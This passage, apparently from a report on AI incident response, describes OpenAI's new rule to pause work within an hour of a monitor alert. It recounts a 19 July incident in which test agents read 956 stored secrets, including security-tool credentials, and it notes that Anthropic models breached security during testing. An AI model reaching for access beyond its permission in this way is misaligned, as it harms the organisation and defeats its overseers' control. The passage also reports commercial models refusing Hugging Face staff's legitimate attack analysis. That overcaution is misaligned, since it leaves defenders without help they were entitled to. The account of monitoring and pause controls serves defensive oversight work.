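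A new rule on stopping is therefore probably the more important change. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, as the crew on a carrier's deck would when in doubt.

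On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security tools. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Under the new rule, the pause would have come by about 13:03, roughly 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI is also deciding in advance who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is building tools to halt whole classes of tests at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

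Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously and to check its testing partners more strictly. It also began discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists organizational changes and a temporary halt in training.

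After the attack spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Commercial AI models had refused to help its staff analyse the attack because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. The staff used an open model on their own computers instead, and Hugging Face now advises other organizations to have one tested and ready before they need it.
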